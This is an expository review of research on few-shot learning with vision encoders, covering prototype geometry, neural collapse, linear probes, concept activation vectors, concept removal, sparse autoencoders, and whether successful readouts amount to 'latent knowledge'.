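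Snell and colleagues trained their encoders specifically for this task. At each step, the program picked some of the training categories, computed a prototype for each from a few images, and adjusted the encoder so that other images fell near the right prototype. They then tested the encoders on new ImageNet categories, five at a time, where guessing gives 20 per cent. Accuracy was 49.4 per cent with one example per category and 68.2 per cent with five. It was 28.9 and 49.8 per cent when new images were compared with individual examples, using features from an ordinary classifier.

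Special training later turned out to matter less than these figures suggest. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (Galanti, György and Hutter, 2021) cites work from 2020 in which ordinary classifiers trained on many categories did as well as encoders designed for few-shot learning. Ordinary classifiers are the more useful case here because their training does not reward separating new categories.

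### A thousand new categories

In *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) report the most thorough test of ordinary classifiers. They took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and chose 1,000 other categories from the full ImageNet collection, with 500 images of each. They used only the most specific categories, such as "wildebeest" rather than "mammal". For every pair of new categories, they computed a prototype of each from a few images and tested which prototype was nearer to other images.

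The nearer prototype was the right one 98.6 per cent of the time with five examples per category, and 92.0 per cent with one. With five examples, the same test gave about 56 per cent for an untrained ResNet-50 and 66 per cent for raw pixels, so the untrained network's random layers made the categories harder to tell apart. Training therefore accounts for nearly all of the advantage over guessing.

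These tests are all choices between two categories, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Picking the right category out of 1,000 is much harder. An error rate of 1.4 per cent against each of the 999 other categories means that, on average, about 14 wrong prototypes are nearer to an image than the right one. In ImageNet-CoG, a label-trained ResNet-50 got fewer than half the images right with eight examples per category. Sorscher and colleagues also chose the categories with the most photographs, regardless of how similar they were to the training categories, so their average may include many categories that closely resemble ImageNet's.

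Several other results suggest that the readout contributed little. A max-margin classifier, which finds the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, did better than prototypes only with more than about eight examples per category. Readouts from about 200 randomly chosen units did nearly as well as readouts from all 2,048. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also did better on the new categories, with a correlation of 0.92 across architectures. Encoders trained with SimCLR or CLIP did well too, so category labels weren't necessary for training the encoder.

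### Predicting the error from the geometry

Sorscher and colleagues also derived a formula for the error. They treat the images of a category as an ellipsoid, a stretched ball of points, with a centre x_a and a radius R_i along each of its axes. For a choice between categories a and b with m examples of each, the predicted share of a's images that the prototypes misclassify is H(SNR_a). Here H(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, and SNR_a is a signal-to-noise ratio. Its main terms are

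SNR_a = ½ · [ ‖Δx‖² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m ] / √[ 1/(D_a·m) + ‖Δx·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δx·U_a‖² ]

- The signal, ‖Δx‖², is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a², which measures how widely the images of category a spread around their centre. Categories that are far apart for their size are easier to tell apart.
- The bias, (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m, compares the sizes of the two categories. A prototype averaged from a few examples misses the true centre, and it misses by more when the category is wide. This adds to the distance between the prototype and a typical image, so images of the wider category too often end up nearer to the other prototype.
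- The dimensionality, D_a = (ΣR_i²)²/ΣR_i⁴, counts the directions in which images of category a vary. It is 1 if they vary along a single line and 35 if they vary equally in 35 directions.
- The overlap terms, ‖Δx·U_a‖² and ‖Δx·U_b‖², measure how much each category varies along the line between the two centres. A coati that lies far along this line towards the numbats will be nearer to the wrong prototype. More examples can't correct this, which is why m doesn't divide the term for category a.

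The bias can be large. With one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the prototypes classified 87 per cent of the gentians correctly but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos, which is worse than guessing.

Higher dimensionality helps because it makes the distances from a labelled example to other members of its category more uniform. A readout can also build more arbitrary boundaries when a representation has more dimensions, but D_a is the number of directions in which one category varies, not the number of units, and in ResNet-50 it is only about 35. Suppose coatis differed only in how dark their fur was. If the one labelled example were very dark, pale coatis would be far from it and dark ones close, so the distance would depend mostly on which example we had. If the same amount of variation were divided among 35 independent directions, the differences would largely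 average out. All coatis would then be at nearly the same distance from the example, and even a small extra distance to the numbat prototype would be enough to identify them.

To see the size of the effect, take two equally wide categories with a signal of 0.4 and no overlap. Their centres are then closer together than a typical image is to its own centre. These are the errors that the formula predicts:

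| Dimensionality | Examples per category | Predicted error (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 35 | 1 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 15.9 |

If instead one thirty-fifth of each category's variation lies along the line between the centres, the error with 35 dimensions rises to 7.6 per cent with five examples and would still be 3.1 per cent with unlimited examples.

The predictions closely matched the measured errors for the new ImageNet categories. However, Sorscher and colleagues estimated the centres and radii from hundreds of labelled images per category. The formula therefore explains why five examples are enough, but someone with only five examples could not use it to predict whether they would be enough.

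In trained networks, the error fell steadily from layer to layer. It fell in the early layers because dimensionality rose and overlap fell. In the last few layers, dimensionality fell again, but the error kept falling because the centres moved apart. The geometry of the new categories was very similar to that of the 1,000 training categories, with a slightly weaker signal and slightly more overlap. This is good evidence that label training teaches more than the labels, at least when the labels are as varied as ImageNet's. Training on more categories also steadily improved the results on new ones.

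High dimensionality has a drawback. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) compares few-shot learning with a task in which a linear readout divides familiar categories into two arbitrary groups. The number of categories the readout can divide falls roughly in inverse proportion to a closely related measure of dimensionality. An encoder that is ideal for its training categories may therefore not be ideal for learning new ones.

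### Comparisons with the brain

The formula also works for brains, although they seem to reach low error in a different way. Sorscher and colleagues applied it to recordings from 168 sites in a late visual area of macaques viewing pictures of 64 objects. With these recordings, prototypes built from five examples gave the correct answer in 84 per cent of two-way choices, compared with 80 per cent for AlexNet and 93 per cent for ResNet-50 on the same pictures.

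*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2025) used brain scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. The formula again predicted the error with five examples very well. Across the areas of human visual cortex, the signal-to-noise ratio tended to rise when category centres moved apart (a correlation of 0.48) and to fall slightly when dimensionality rose (−0.25). In the first half of the layers of trained networks, the ratio rose with dimensionality (0.40) and had no clear relation to the distance between centres. Most of this analysis used activity predicted by a model of each brain, because the scans are noisy, but the raw scans gave similar results.

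They also found that dimensionality usually fell when the centres moved apart, in brains and in both trained and untrained networks. In untrained networks the two changes cancelled out, leaving the signal-to-noise ratio no better at the end than at the start. So the trade-off exists even without training, but training lets a network gain more from one property than it loses from the other.

### Tight clusters and new categories

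Galanti and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on neural collapse. They argue that when a network is trained on many categories with many images of each, its tight clustering of the training images carries over to new images and then to new categories. They measure clustering by comparing the spread of two categories with the distance between their averages μ_a and μ_b:

V(a, b) = (Var_a + Var_b) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖²)

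Var_a is the average squared distance of a's images from μ_a. To see why a small V is enough for classification by prototypes, suppose that the two categories have equal spread, that their averages are a distance d apart, and that we know both averages exactly. An image of category a is nearer to the wrong average only if it deviates from its own average by more than d/2 in the direction of the other. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a share Var_a/(d/2)², or 4V, of the images deviate that far. If V is 0.01, the error is at most 4 per cent. A small V also means that the average of a few examples is close to the true average, relative to d.

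Clusters don't have to be this tight, however. For equally wide categories, V is one divided by Sorscher's signal. In the example with a signal of 0.4, V is 2.5, so the bound of 4V is 10, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. Yet with 35 dimensions and no overlap, the predicted error was 0.4 per cent. V adds up variation in all directions, but when the averages are known, only variation towards the other category causes errors. This is a good reason to count only the directions that matter for a decision, as *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* does.

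The theory's main assumption is that the training categories and the new ones are random draws from the same population of categories. If so, tight clustering on many training categories is unlikely to be a coincidence, so we should expect it on new ones too. In *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), the same three researchers concede that their first analysis relied on "several unrealistic assumptions" and derive a new bound. This bound on the error for new categories is the sum of a term for the clustering of the training images and two other terms. One falls as 1/√m, where m is now the number of images per training category, and the other as 1/√l, where l is the number of training categories. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review, also interprets the theory as requiring many training categories and many images of each. Sorscher's finding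 that more training categories lead to better few-shot learning fits this well.

The first step, from training images to new images of the same categories, may not always hold. In Hui and colleagues' networks, the features of test images never fully collapsed, and collapse that occurs only on training images can't help with new categories.

A more serious objection comes from Kornblith and colleagues, whose more tightly packed networks gave worse readouts on other image collections. The earlier example of the labels "animal" and "vehicle" shows how tight clustering can help in one case and do harm in another. Cats and dogs are centred at (1, g) and (1, −g), and cars and lorries at (−1, g) and (−1, −g). Suppose that images vary around their own category's centre with a variance of 0.01. If training shrinks g from 1 to 0.1, V changes like this:

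| Pair | V when g = 1 | V when g = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Animal and vehicle | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Cat and dog | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

Images with the same training label cluster much more tightly, but cats and dogs become much harder to tell apart from a few examples. The harm would be smaller if the variance around each category's centre also shrank. The theory doesn't cover this case, because cats and dogs are parts of a training category rather than new draws from the population that "animal" and "vehicle" came from. Kornblith's worst results were for models of car, which are much finer categories than ImageNet labels such as "minivan", so these results don't refute the theory, but they do show that it leaves out an important class of new categories.

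The number of examples matters too. Kornblith's readouts were trained on whole training sets, so they could use small differences that a five-example prototype would miss. In ImageNet-CoG, training with labels beat DINO mainly when there were few examples and the new categories resembled the training categories. Galanti's argument should apply best under those conditions.

### Errors caused by a few rivals

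Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, tested prototypes on 36 models of images, sound and text. They made each prototype by averaging all the available examples of a category, about 1,300 images each for ImageNet, so this was not few-shot learning. The test was also much harder than a choice between two categories, because each image had to match the right one of 1,000 prototypes. The largest DINOv3 model got 85.5 per cent right. A max-margin classifier fitted on the same representations did only 3.0 points better, and on average 4.7 points better across 15 vision models. Avidan and colleagues note that prototypes do little better than guessing when the labels are shuffled or the representations are random, so the accuracy must come from the encoder.

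They then looked for the cause of the errors. For each category, they kept the centre fixed and applied a random rotation to the images' deviations from it. This preserved the size of every category and the distances between the centres, but the images no longer tended to vary specifically towards other categories. Accuracy rose from 85.5 to 100 per cent, so the errors came from variation towards other categories, much like Sorscher's overlap terms. Only a few other categories mattered in each case. For leopards they included snow leopards, jaguars and cheetahs, and for king crabs they included plates, on which people often photograph the crabs.

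Avidan and colleagues conclude that tighter clusters do not explain why larger models are more accurate. Their evidence is strongest for language. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy at predicting words rose from 40.6 per cent in the smallest model to 56.6 per cent in the largest, while the average radius of a category grew from 1.98 to 2.20. In the DINOv3 vision transformers, the radius fell from 1.68 to 1.29 as accuracy rose from 70.6 to 85.5 per cent. The only exception was the largest model, which had a radius of 1.50 and the same accuracy as the next largest. Tighter clusters could therefore still be part of the reason larger vision models are more accurate.

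### Prototypes from words

Sorscher and colleagues also made prototypes without any photographs of the new categories, which gave the readout even less to learn from than five examples. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that record which words occur near each other in text. They found the rotation, shift and change of scale that best matched the vectors for ImageNet's 1,000 labels to the centres of those categories in ResNet-50. They then applied the same transformation to the word vectors for the new categories' names and used the results as prototypes. These were right in 93.4 per cent of two-way choices, slightly better than prototypes made from one photograph.

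This transformation cannot stretch some directions more than others, so it can do little to create a distinction that the word vectors and the encoder don't already share. The result also supports a weak version of the convergence argument, because the word vectors came from text alone and the network was trained on labelled photographs.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, used a more flexible transformation. CLIP's image and text encoders share one space, so CLIP can compare a photograph with a phrase such as "red food". To give other encoders the same ability, Moayeri and colleagues passed ImageNet's training photographs through both an encoder f and CLIP's image encoder g. They then found the matrix W and offset b that minimise

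average of ‖Wᵀf(x) + b − g(x)‖²

After this step, they could classify any image without category labels by finding the phrase whose CLIP vector was most similar to Wᵀf(x) + b. On a task with 17 broad groups of ImageNet categories, such as insects and carnivores, vision transformers trained without labels reached 85 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give about 6 per cent. In another test, they used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to detect 28 attributes of objects in photographs, again by similarity to phrases. The average score was 0.8 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

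Moayeri and colleagues conclude that models "learn far more than what they are taught" and make many concepts roughly linearly separable. They also argue from the success of transfer learning that if a little labelled data is enough for a "new" concept, the model must already have represented it to some extent. Sorscher's untrained baseline supports part of this argument, because it shows that training created most of the structure that makes five examples sufficient.

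The alignment with CLIP is weaker evidence than it first appears. If t is the CLIP vector for "insect", the similarity score before normalisation is

t·(Wᵀf(x) + b) = (Wt)·f(x) + t·b

This is a linear readout with weights Wt. Because W comes from a least-squares fit, a linear regression trained to predict CLIP's "insect" score for every training photograph would have exactly the same weights. The method needs no human labels, but in effect it fits a readout on over a million examples that CLIP has scored, so it doesn't limit what the readout can learn the way five examples do. Running the same procedure on an untrained encoder would show how much the fitting contributes.

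With this method, most of the encoders did only slightly better than guessing at recognising digits, although most did better than CLIP at recognising colours. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not represent what distinguishes one digit from another, since this would be of little use for ImageNet photographs. But they fitted W on ImageNet photographs, few of which show isolated digits, so W may not capture differences between digits that the encoders do represent. A prototype test with five examples of each digit would help to separate the two explanations.

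## What a linear readout shows about what a model knows

Researchers who find an unlabelled concept with a readout often say that the model has learned the concept, or even that it knows it. Such statements can mean at least four things:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present | Some method, however complex, recovers the concept from representations of new images |
| It is linearly readable | A linear readout does so, and does better than on an untrained encoder if training is to get the credit |
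| The model uses it | Changing the information inside the model changes the output as the concept would lead us to expect |
| The model knows the concept | Researchers disagree, but at the least the model should respond to the concept itself and not to something that usually comes with it |

In the encoder with two coordinates for cats, dogs, cars and lorries, the grouping "cat or lorry" is present but not linearly readable. The difference between cats and dogs is linearly readable, but the animal/vehicle classifier doesn't use it, since replacing a cat's second coordinate with a dog's would leave the output the same.

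The claim that a model's features contain information about a concept is weak, because the pixels already contain that information. Song and Shmatikov's nonlinear readout showed only that the features contain information about race and identity.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) adopts a practical standard from neuroscience, under which a pattern of activity represents something if researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and if changing the pattern changes the system's behaviour as expected. A linear readout tests only the first of these conditions.

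### Stand-ins for a concept

A readout learns from examples, so it can use anything that separates positive examples from negative ones. Taste is a good test case because no photograph shows it directly. *Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) tested encoders on 278 attributes of 1,854 kinds of object, including "tastes sweet", "is dangerous" and "made of wood". The attributes came from an earlier study in which people listed properties of objects. GPT-4o, a language model, decided which attributes applied to each object.

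For each object, the researchers averaged an image encoder's representations of its photographs. They then fitted one linear readout per attribute and tested it on objects left out of the fitting. A readout for sweetness might learn from plums and cakes, for example, and then have to classify raisins. The score is F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, minus the F1 expected from guessing at the attribute's overall frequency. These were the averages over all attributes, on a scale where perfect readouts would score about 89:

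| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | Images and text | 50.1 |
| Gemma | Text alone | 49.8 |
| Swin-V2 | Full ImageNet collection | 47.0 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 44.5 |
| MaxViT | Labels of the full ImageNet collection | 43.3 |
| MaxViT | Labels of ImageNet-1K | 29.0 |
| SigLIP with random weights | None | 15.4 |

Training clearly helped, though it helped the network trained on ImageNet-1K's labels least. In a second test, the readouts predicted people's ratings of 155 objects for qualities such as brightness and pain. The typical error was 1.37 points for the ImageNet-1K network, 1.43 for the untrained SigLIP and 0.80 for DINOv2.

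On "tastes sweet", readouts from Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder both scored 72.9, slightly above Gemma's 71.8. Object category might explain this. Oneata and colleagues point out that the objects labelled as tasting sweet or good are all foods, which an encoder can learn to recognise by sight.

Recognising food probably isn't enough to explain the score, though. GPT-4o labelled 335 objects, or 18 per cent of the collection, as tasting good, so suppose that foods make up about that share. A readout that called every food sweet would find all the sweet objects, but its precision would equal the share of foods that are sweet. It would score 72.9 only if about three-quarters of foods were sweet, which seems too high given how many are savoury. So the readouts seem to separate sweet foods from other foods, but they could do this by recognising narrower categories of food, such as fruit and cakes,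 rather than taste.

Across attributes, readouts did better when more of an attribute's objects belonged to a single broad category. The correlation was 0.55 for DINOv2 and 0.59 for CLIP's image encoder, so this overlap with category accounts for about a third of the variation in performance between attributes. Some stand-ins for an attribute are easier to spot than category. Readouts for "has 4 legs" from Swin-V2 and CLIP's image encoder classified tablecloths as four-legged, probably because photographs of tablecloths also show tables. A stricter test of sweetness would use only foods and include pairs that look alike, such as sugared and salted popcorn.

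### Concept activation vectors

To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to connect the readout to the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, do this with derivatives. To test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra", they follow these steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images, and pass both through the network up to a chosen layer.
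2. Fit a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, is the concept activation vector.
3. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the network's zebra score h changes as the representation moves in that direction. This sensitivity is S = ∇h·v, where ∇h is the gradient of the score.
4. Calculate the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.
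5. Repeat with other random images, typically 500 times, and reject the concept unless the share differs consistently from one half.

In two widely used image classifiers, stripes mattered for "zebra" and red for "fire engine". The concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although nobody had explicitly trained the networks to recognise gender. For "dumbbell", 30 images per concept were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts tested.

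Kim and colleagues tested the method on networks trained with photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a word printed on it. In one training set the word always matched the picture, and in others random words replaced some of the correct ones. The networks' accuracy on photographs without words indicated how much they relied on the picture. For cabs they relied mainly on the picture in every case, and for cucumbers they relied on it more as more words were replaced. The concept scores closely followed both patterns. People who looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, identified the more important concept only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

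This is good evidence that the method can work, but the score counts only the sign of S, so a concept with a tiny effect on every zebra photograph gets the highest possible score.

The direction v may also include more than the concept. In the example with two coordinates x and y, suppose we compare photographs of cats with random photographs of dogs, cars and lorries. The boundary furthest from the nearest examples is x + y = 1, so v is (0.71, 0.71). If the animal score is 10x, its sensitivity to v is 7.1 for every animal, and "cat" gets the highest possible score for "animal". This happens because v partly reflects the fact that cats are animals, even though the classifier ignores the difference between cats and dogs. If we compare cats only with dogs, v is (0, 1) and the sensitivity is zero. Kim and colleagues make this kind of comparison for related concepts, such as stripes against dots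 and meshes.

### Removing a direction

Another way to test for use is to remove the concept and measure the change in the output. If w is the readout's direction, scaled to length 1, the researcher replaces each representation h with

h − (w·h)w

so that nothing varies along w any more. Other directions may still contain the concept, so researchers often fit a new readout and repeat the step several times. If the model then becomes less accurate at its own task, they conclude that it was using the concept.

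Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. Suppose that a classifier tells animals from vehicles by the first coordinate alone, and that we want to know whether it uses the time of day:

| Photograph | Representation | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Animal at night | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Vehicle at night | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
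| Animal by day | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| Vehicle by day | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The second coordinate is positive at night and negative by day, so a readout could use it alone and make no errors, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But a diagonal boundary, with w = (0.71, 0.71), is 1.41 from the nearest examples, so a max-margin readout has the diagonal boundary. Removing w sends animals at night and vehicles by day to the same point, where the classifier does no better than chance. If the four kinds of photograph are equally common, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent, although it never used the time of day.

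Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this result and tested it on language models. They trained each classifier on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the classifier could not learn to use the concept. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negative words such as "never". Repeatedly removing the concept reduced this classifier to guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated in the data used for removal. In an artificial task, stopping the removal when accuracy began to drop didn't solve the problem, because by then the classifier could depend more on the concept than it had at the start.

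These experiments used text, but the geometry is the same for image encoders. Researchers can reduce the problem by fitting the readout on data in which the concept and the label are uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues also recommend first testing any removal method on a classifier known not to use the concept. If the classifier's accuracy falls, the method is removing something other than the concept.

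Bau and colleagues' experiment on scenes is less open to this objection. They set individual units to zero, without using a readout to choose a direction, and accuracy fell much more for ski resorts than for scenes in general. Removing information that many scenes depend on should have caused errors across more types of scene.

### When a linear readout fails

A failed linear readout does not show that the encoder lacks the concept, because the information may be present in a nonlinear form, as with "cat or lorry". Oneata and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and cite earlier work on word vectors in which small neural networks read attributes more accurately than logistic regression, but they had too few examples to fit such networks themselves.

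The concept may also be easier to read in another layer, as Odonnat and colleagues found for many datasets. In Kim and colleagues' networks, linear classifiers identified colours accurately at every layer but identified objects more accurately in later layers.

Methods that look for the largest differences in a representation can miss a concept even when it is linearly readable. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* demonstrates this with a small network trained to give two answers about lists of 32 binary numbers. The easy answer was a copy of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, but in the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over half of the variance and the hard one for only about 5 per cent.

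The network's final layer is linear, so both answers must be linearly readable from the layer before it. But a plot of the two directions with the most variance shows only two clusters, which correspond to the easy answer. Someone who relied on the plot would conclude that the network had learned nothing else.

The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy answer first. Training it on the hard answer first narrowed the gap. Another reason is that a network can compute a hard answer in several ways. To check whether exactly one of X and Y is true, for instance, it can compute "X or Y" and "not both", or "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods leave different traces in the representation, so the variance due to the hard answer is spread over more directions.

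Lampinen and colleagues show that this can distort comparisons between models. A network trained on both answers looked very similar to one trained only on the easy answer, and very different from one trained only on the hard answer. Networks trained on several hard answers even looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier answers from the same inputs. This is a reason for caution about the argument from convergence, because two vision models may seem alike when both represent the same simple features strongly, even if they otherwise compute quite different things.

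Lampinen and colleagues also give an extreme example, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone without the key could learn almost nothing from the intermediate results, even though the computer uses the hidden information at every step. Image encoders have no evident reason to work like this, but the example shows that a system can use information that is hard to read from its intermediate results.

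### Sparse autoencoders

Readouts, concept activation vectors and removal tests all require someone to choose the concept first. Researchers can instead use a sparse autoencoder to look for recurring patterns in the representations without concept labels. The autoencoder is a small network that approximates each representation as a sum of a few directions from a long list.

Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this method to a DINOv3 encoder. The input x is the encoder's representation of one small patch of an image, a list of 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder computes

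f = max(0, W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f contains the strengths of 16,384 features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from those features. Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·Σf_i

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most are zero for any one patch. A larger λ leaves fewer features active.

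The penalty can lead to features that match categories. If a cat is at (1, 1) and every feature's direction has length 1, two features along the axes reconstruct the cat with strengths of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing directly at the cat needs a strength of only 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower with a feature for cats, even though nobody has labelled them.

Stevens and colleagues tested whether the method could rediscover known concepts. They trained autoencoders on patches from ImageNet photographs and tested them on ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people had outlined objects of 150 classes. For each class, they used labelled training patches to choose the one feature that best predicted it, then measured its average precision on new images. Coverage is the share of classes for which average precision was at least 0.3:

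| Method | Mean average precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| k-means clusters | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Principal components | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.313 | 0.417 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 0.319 | 0.450 |

The Matryoshka version also has to reconstruct the representation from shorter sections at the start of its list, which encourages it to put general features first. Trained on about 56,000 photographs of fish, it reached a coverage of 0.90 for ten body parts, including heads, eyes and dorsal fins. Rare parts were much harder to find than common ones, which makes the method less useful for discovering unusual traits.

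The autoencoder did not use the labels, but the researchers needed them to choose one feature out of 16,384, much as Baek and colleagues needed sorted images to find face units. They tested the feature on new images, so the result is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice. But they did not test an untrained encoder, so we can't tell how much of the structure came from DINOv3's training.

A missing feature also does not show that the encoder lacks the concept. The Matryoshka autoencoder in the table reconstructed only about 30 per cent of the variation in the representations, and the other 70 per cent may contain information about many of the classes it missed.

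### Concepts in DINOv2

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract 32,000 features from DINOv2. The autoencoder reconstructed over 88 per cent of the variation in DINOv2's representations with only eight features active at each image position. Ordinary sparse autoencoders can give different features each time researchers train them, so Fel and colleagues made the results more stable by requiring each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real representations.

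The researchers then examined which DINOv2 features mattered to linear readouts for various tasks. For many ImageNet categories, one important feature was active everywhere except on the object. Someone who looked only at where it was active might have called it "background", but it was active only when the object was in the picture, and masking the object turned it off. For estimating depth, the readouts used features that respond to converging lines, shadows and changes in texture, although DINOv2's training included no depth labels.

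In a 2025 blog post about the work, Fel, Wang and colleagues describe hundreds of features that are active only in the registers, extra positions that don't correspond to any part of the image. These features respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or artistic style. A readout that used only the image patches might miss them.

These results show which features the added readouts use, but not which ones DINOv2 needs for its own training task. They are therefore weaker evidence of what the network itself uses than Bau and colleagues' experiments on a network's own labels.

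Fel and colleagues also question whether single directions describe concepts well. Some of the directions they found were more similar to each other than the usual theory predicts, and the representations of patches within an image varied smoothly between a few extremes. They suggest that concepts may be regions. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of several vectors, so its possible outputs fill a region with some of those vectors at the corners. The layer then adds its heads' outputs together. "Rabbit" might be one corner of an animal region, and a representation could become more rabbit-like only until it reached that corner.

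If Fel and colleagues' working hypothesis is right, we couldn't work out the separate regions from one layer's output alone. A regular hexagon, for example, is the sum of two triangles but also of three line segments, so the hexagon wouldn't show whether the model had combined two three-way distinctions or three two-way ones. A linear readout could still separate rabbits from other animals, but its success wouldn't show that the model's own computation uses the readout's direction. The evidence for the hypothesis is still preliminary.

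### "Latent knowledge"

Some researchers call what a readout finds "latent knowledge", meaning knowledge that a model has but doesn't express in its output. There is a reasonable case for the term, because people know many things that nobody has asked them about, and asking doesn't create the knowledge. Similarly, when five labelled photographs are enough for a readout to learn a new category, as in Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, the readout seems to reveal a distinction that the trained encoder already made.

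The main objection is that successful decoding doesn't settle what a representation means. Lampinen and colleagues cite neuroscientists who argue that inferring the content of brain activity from decoding can be logically invalid. A readout for sweetness may succeed because the encoder separates cakes and fruit from other foods, and the person who fitted the readout supplied the connection with taste. Kumar and colleagues also note that a representation can contain a feature that the model doesn't use. A feature that makes no difference to what the model does is hard to call knowledge.

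Once someone attaches a readout for cats and dogs to an encoder, the combined system uses the difference between the two animals. This could be a defence of the term, but the knowledge then belongs to the encoder and readout together, and it depends partly on the labels used to fit the readout.

For most unlabelled concepts, it is therefore more accurate to say that the information is linearly readable than that the model knows the concept. The word "knowledge" is easier to defend when researchers have also shown that the model uses the information, as Bau and colleagues did in their experiment on scenes. Even that would leave some doubt about whether a model knows sweetness, because a cake made with salt instead of sugar can look the same in a photograph.
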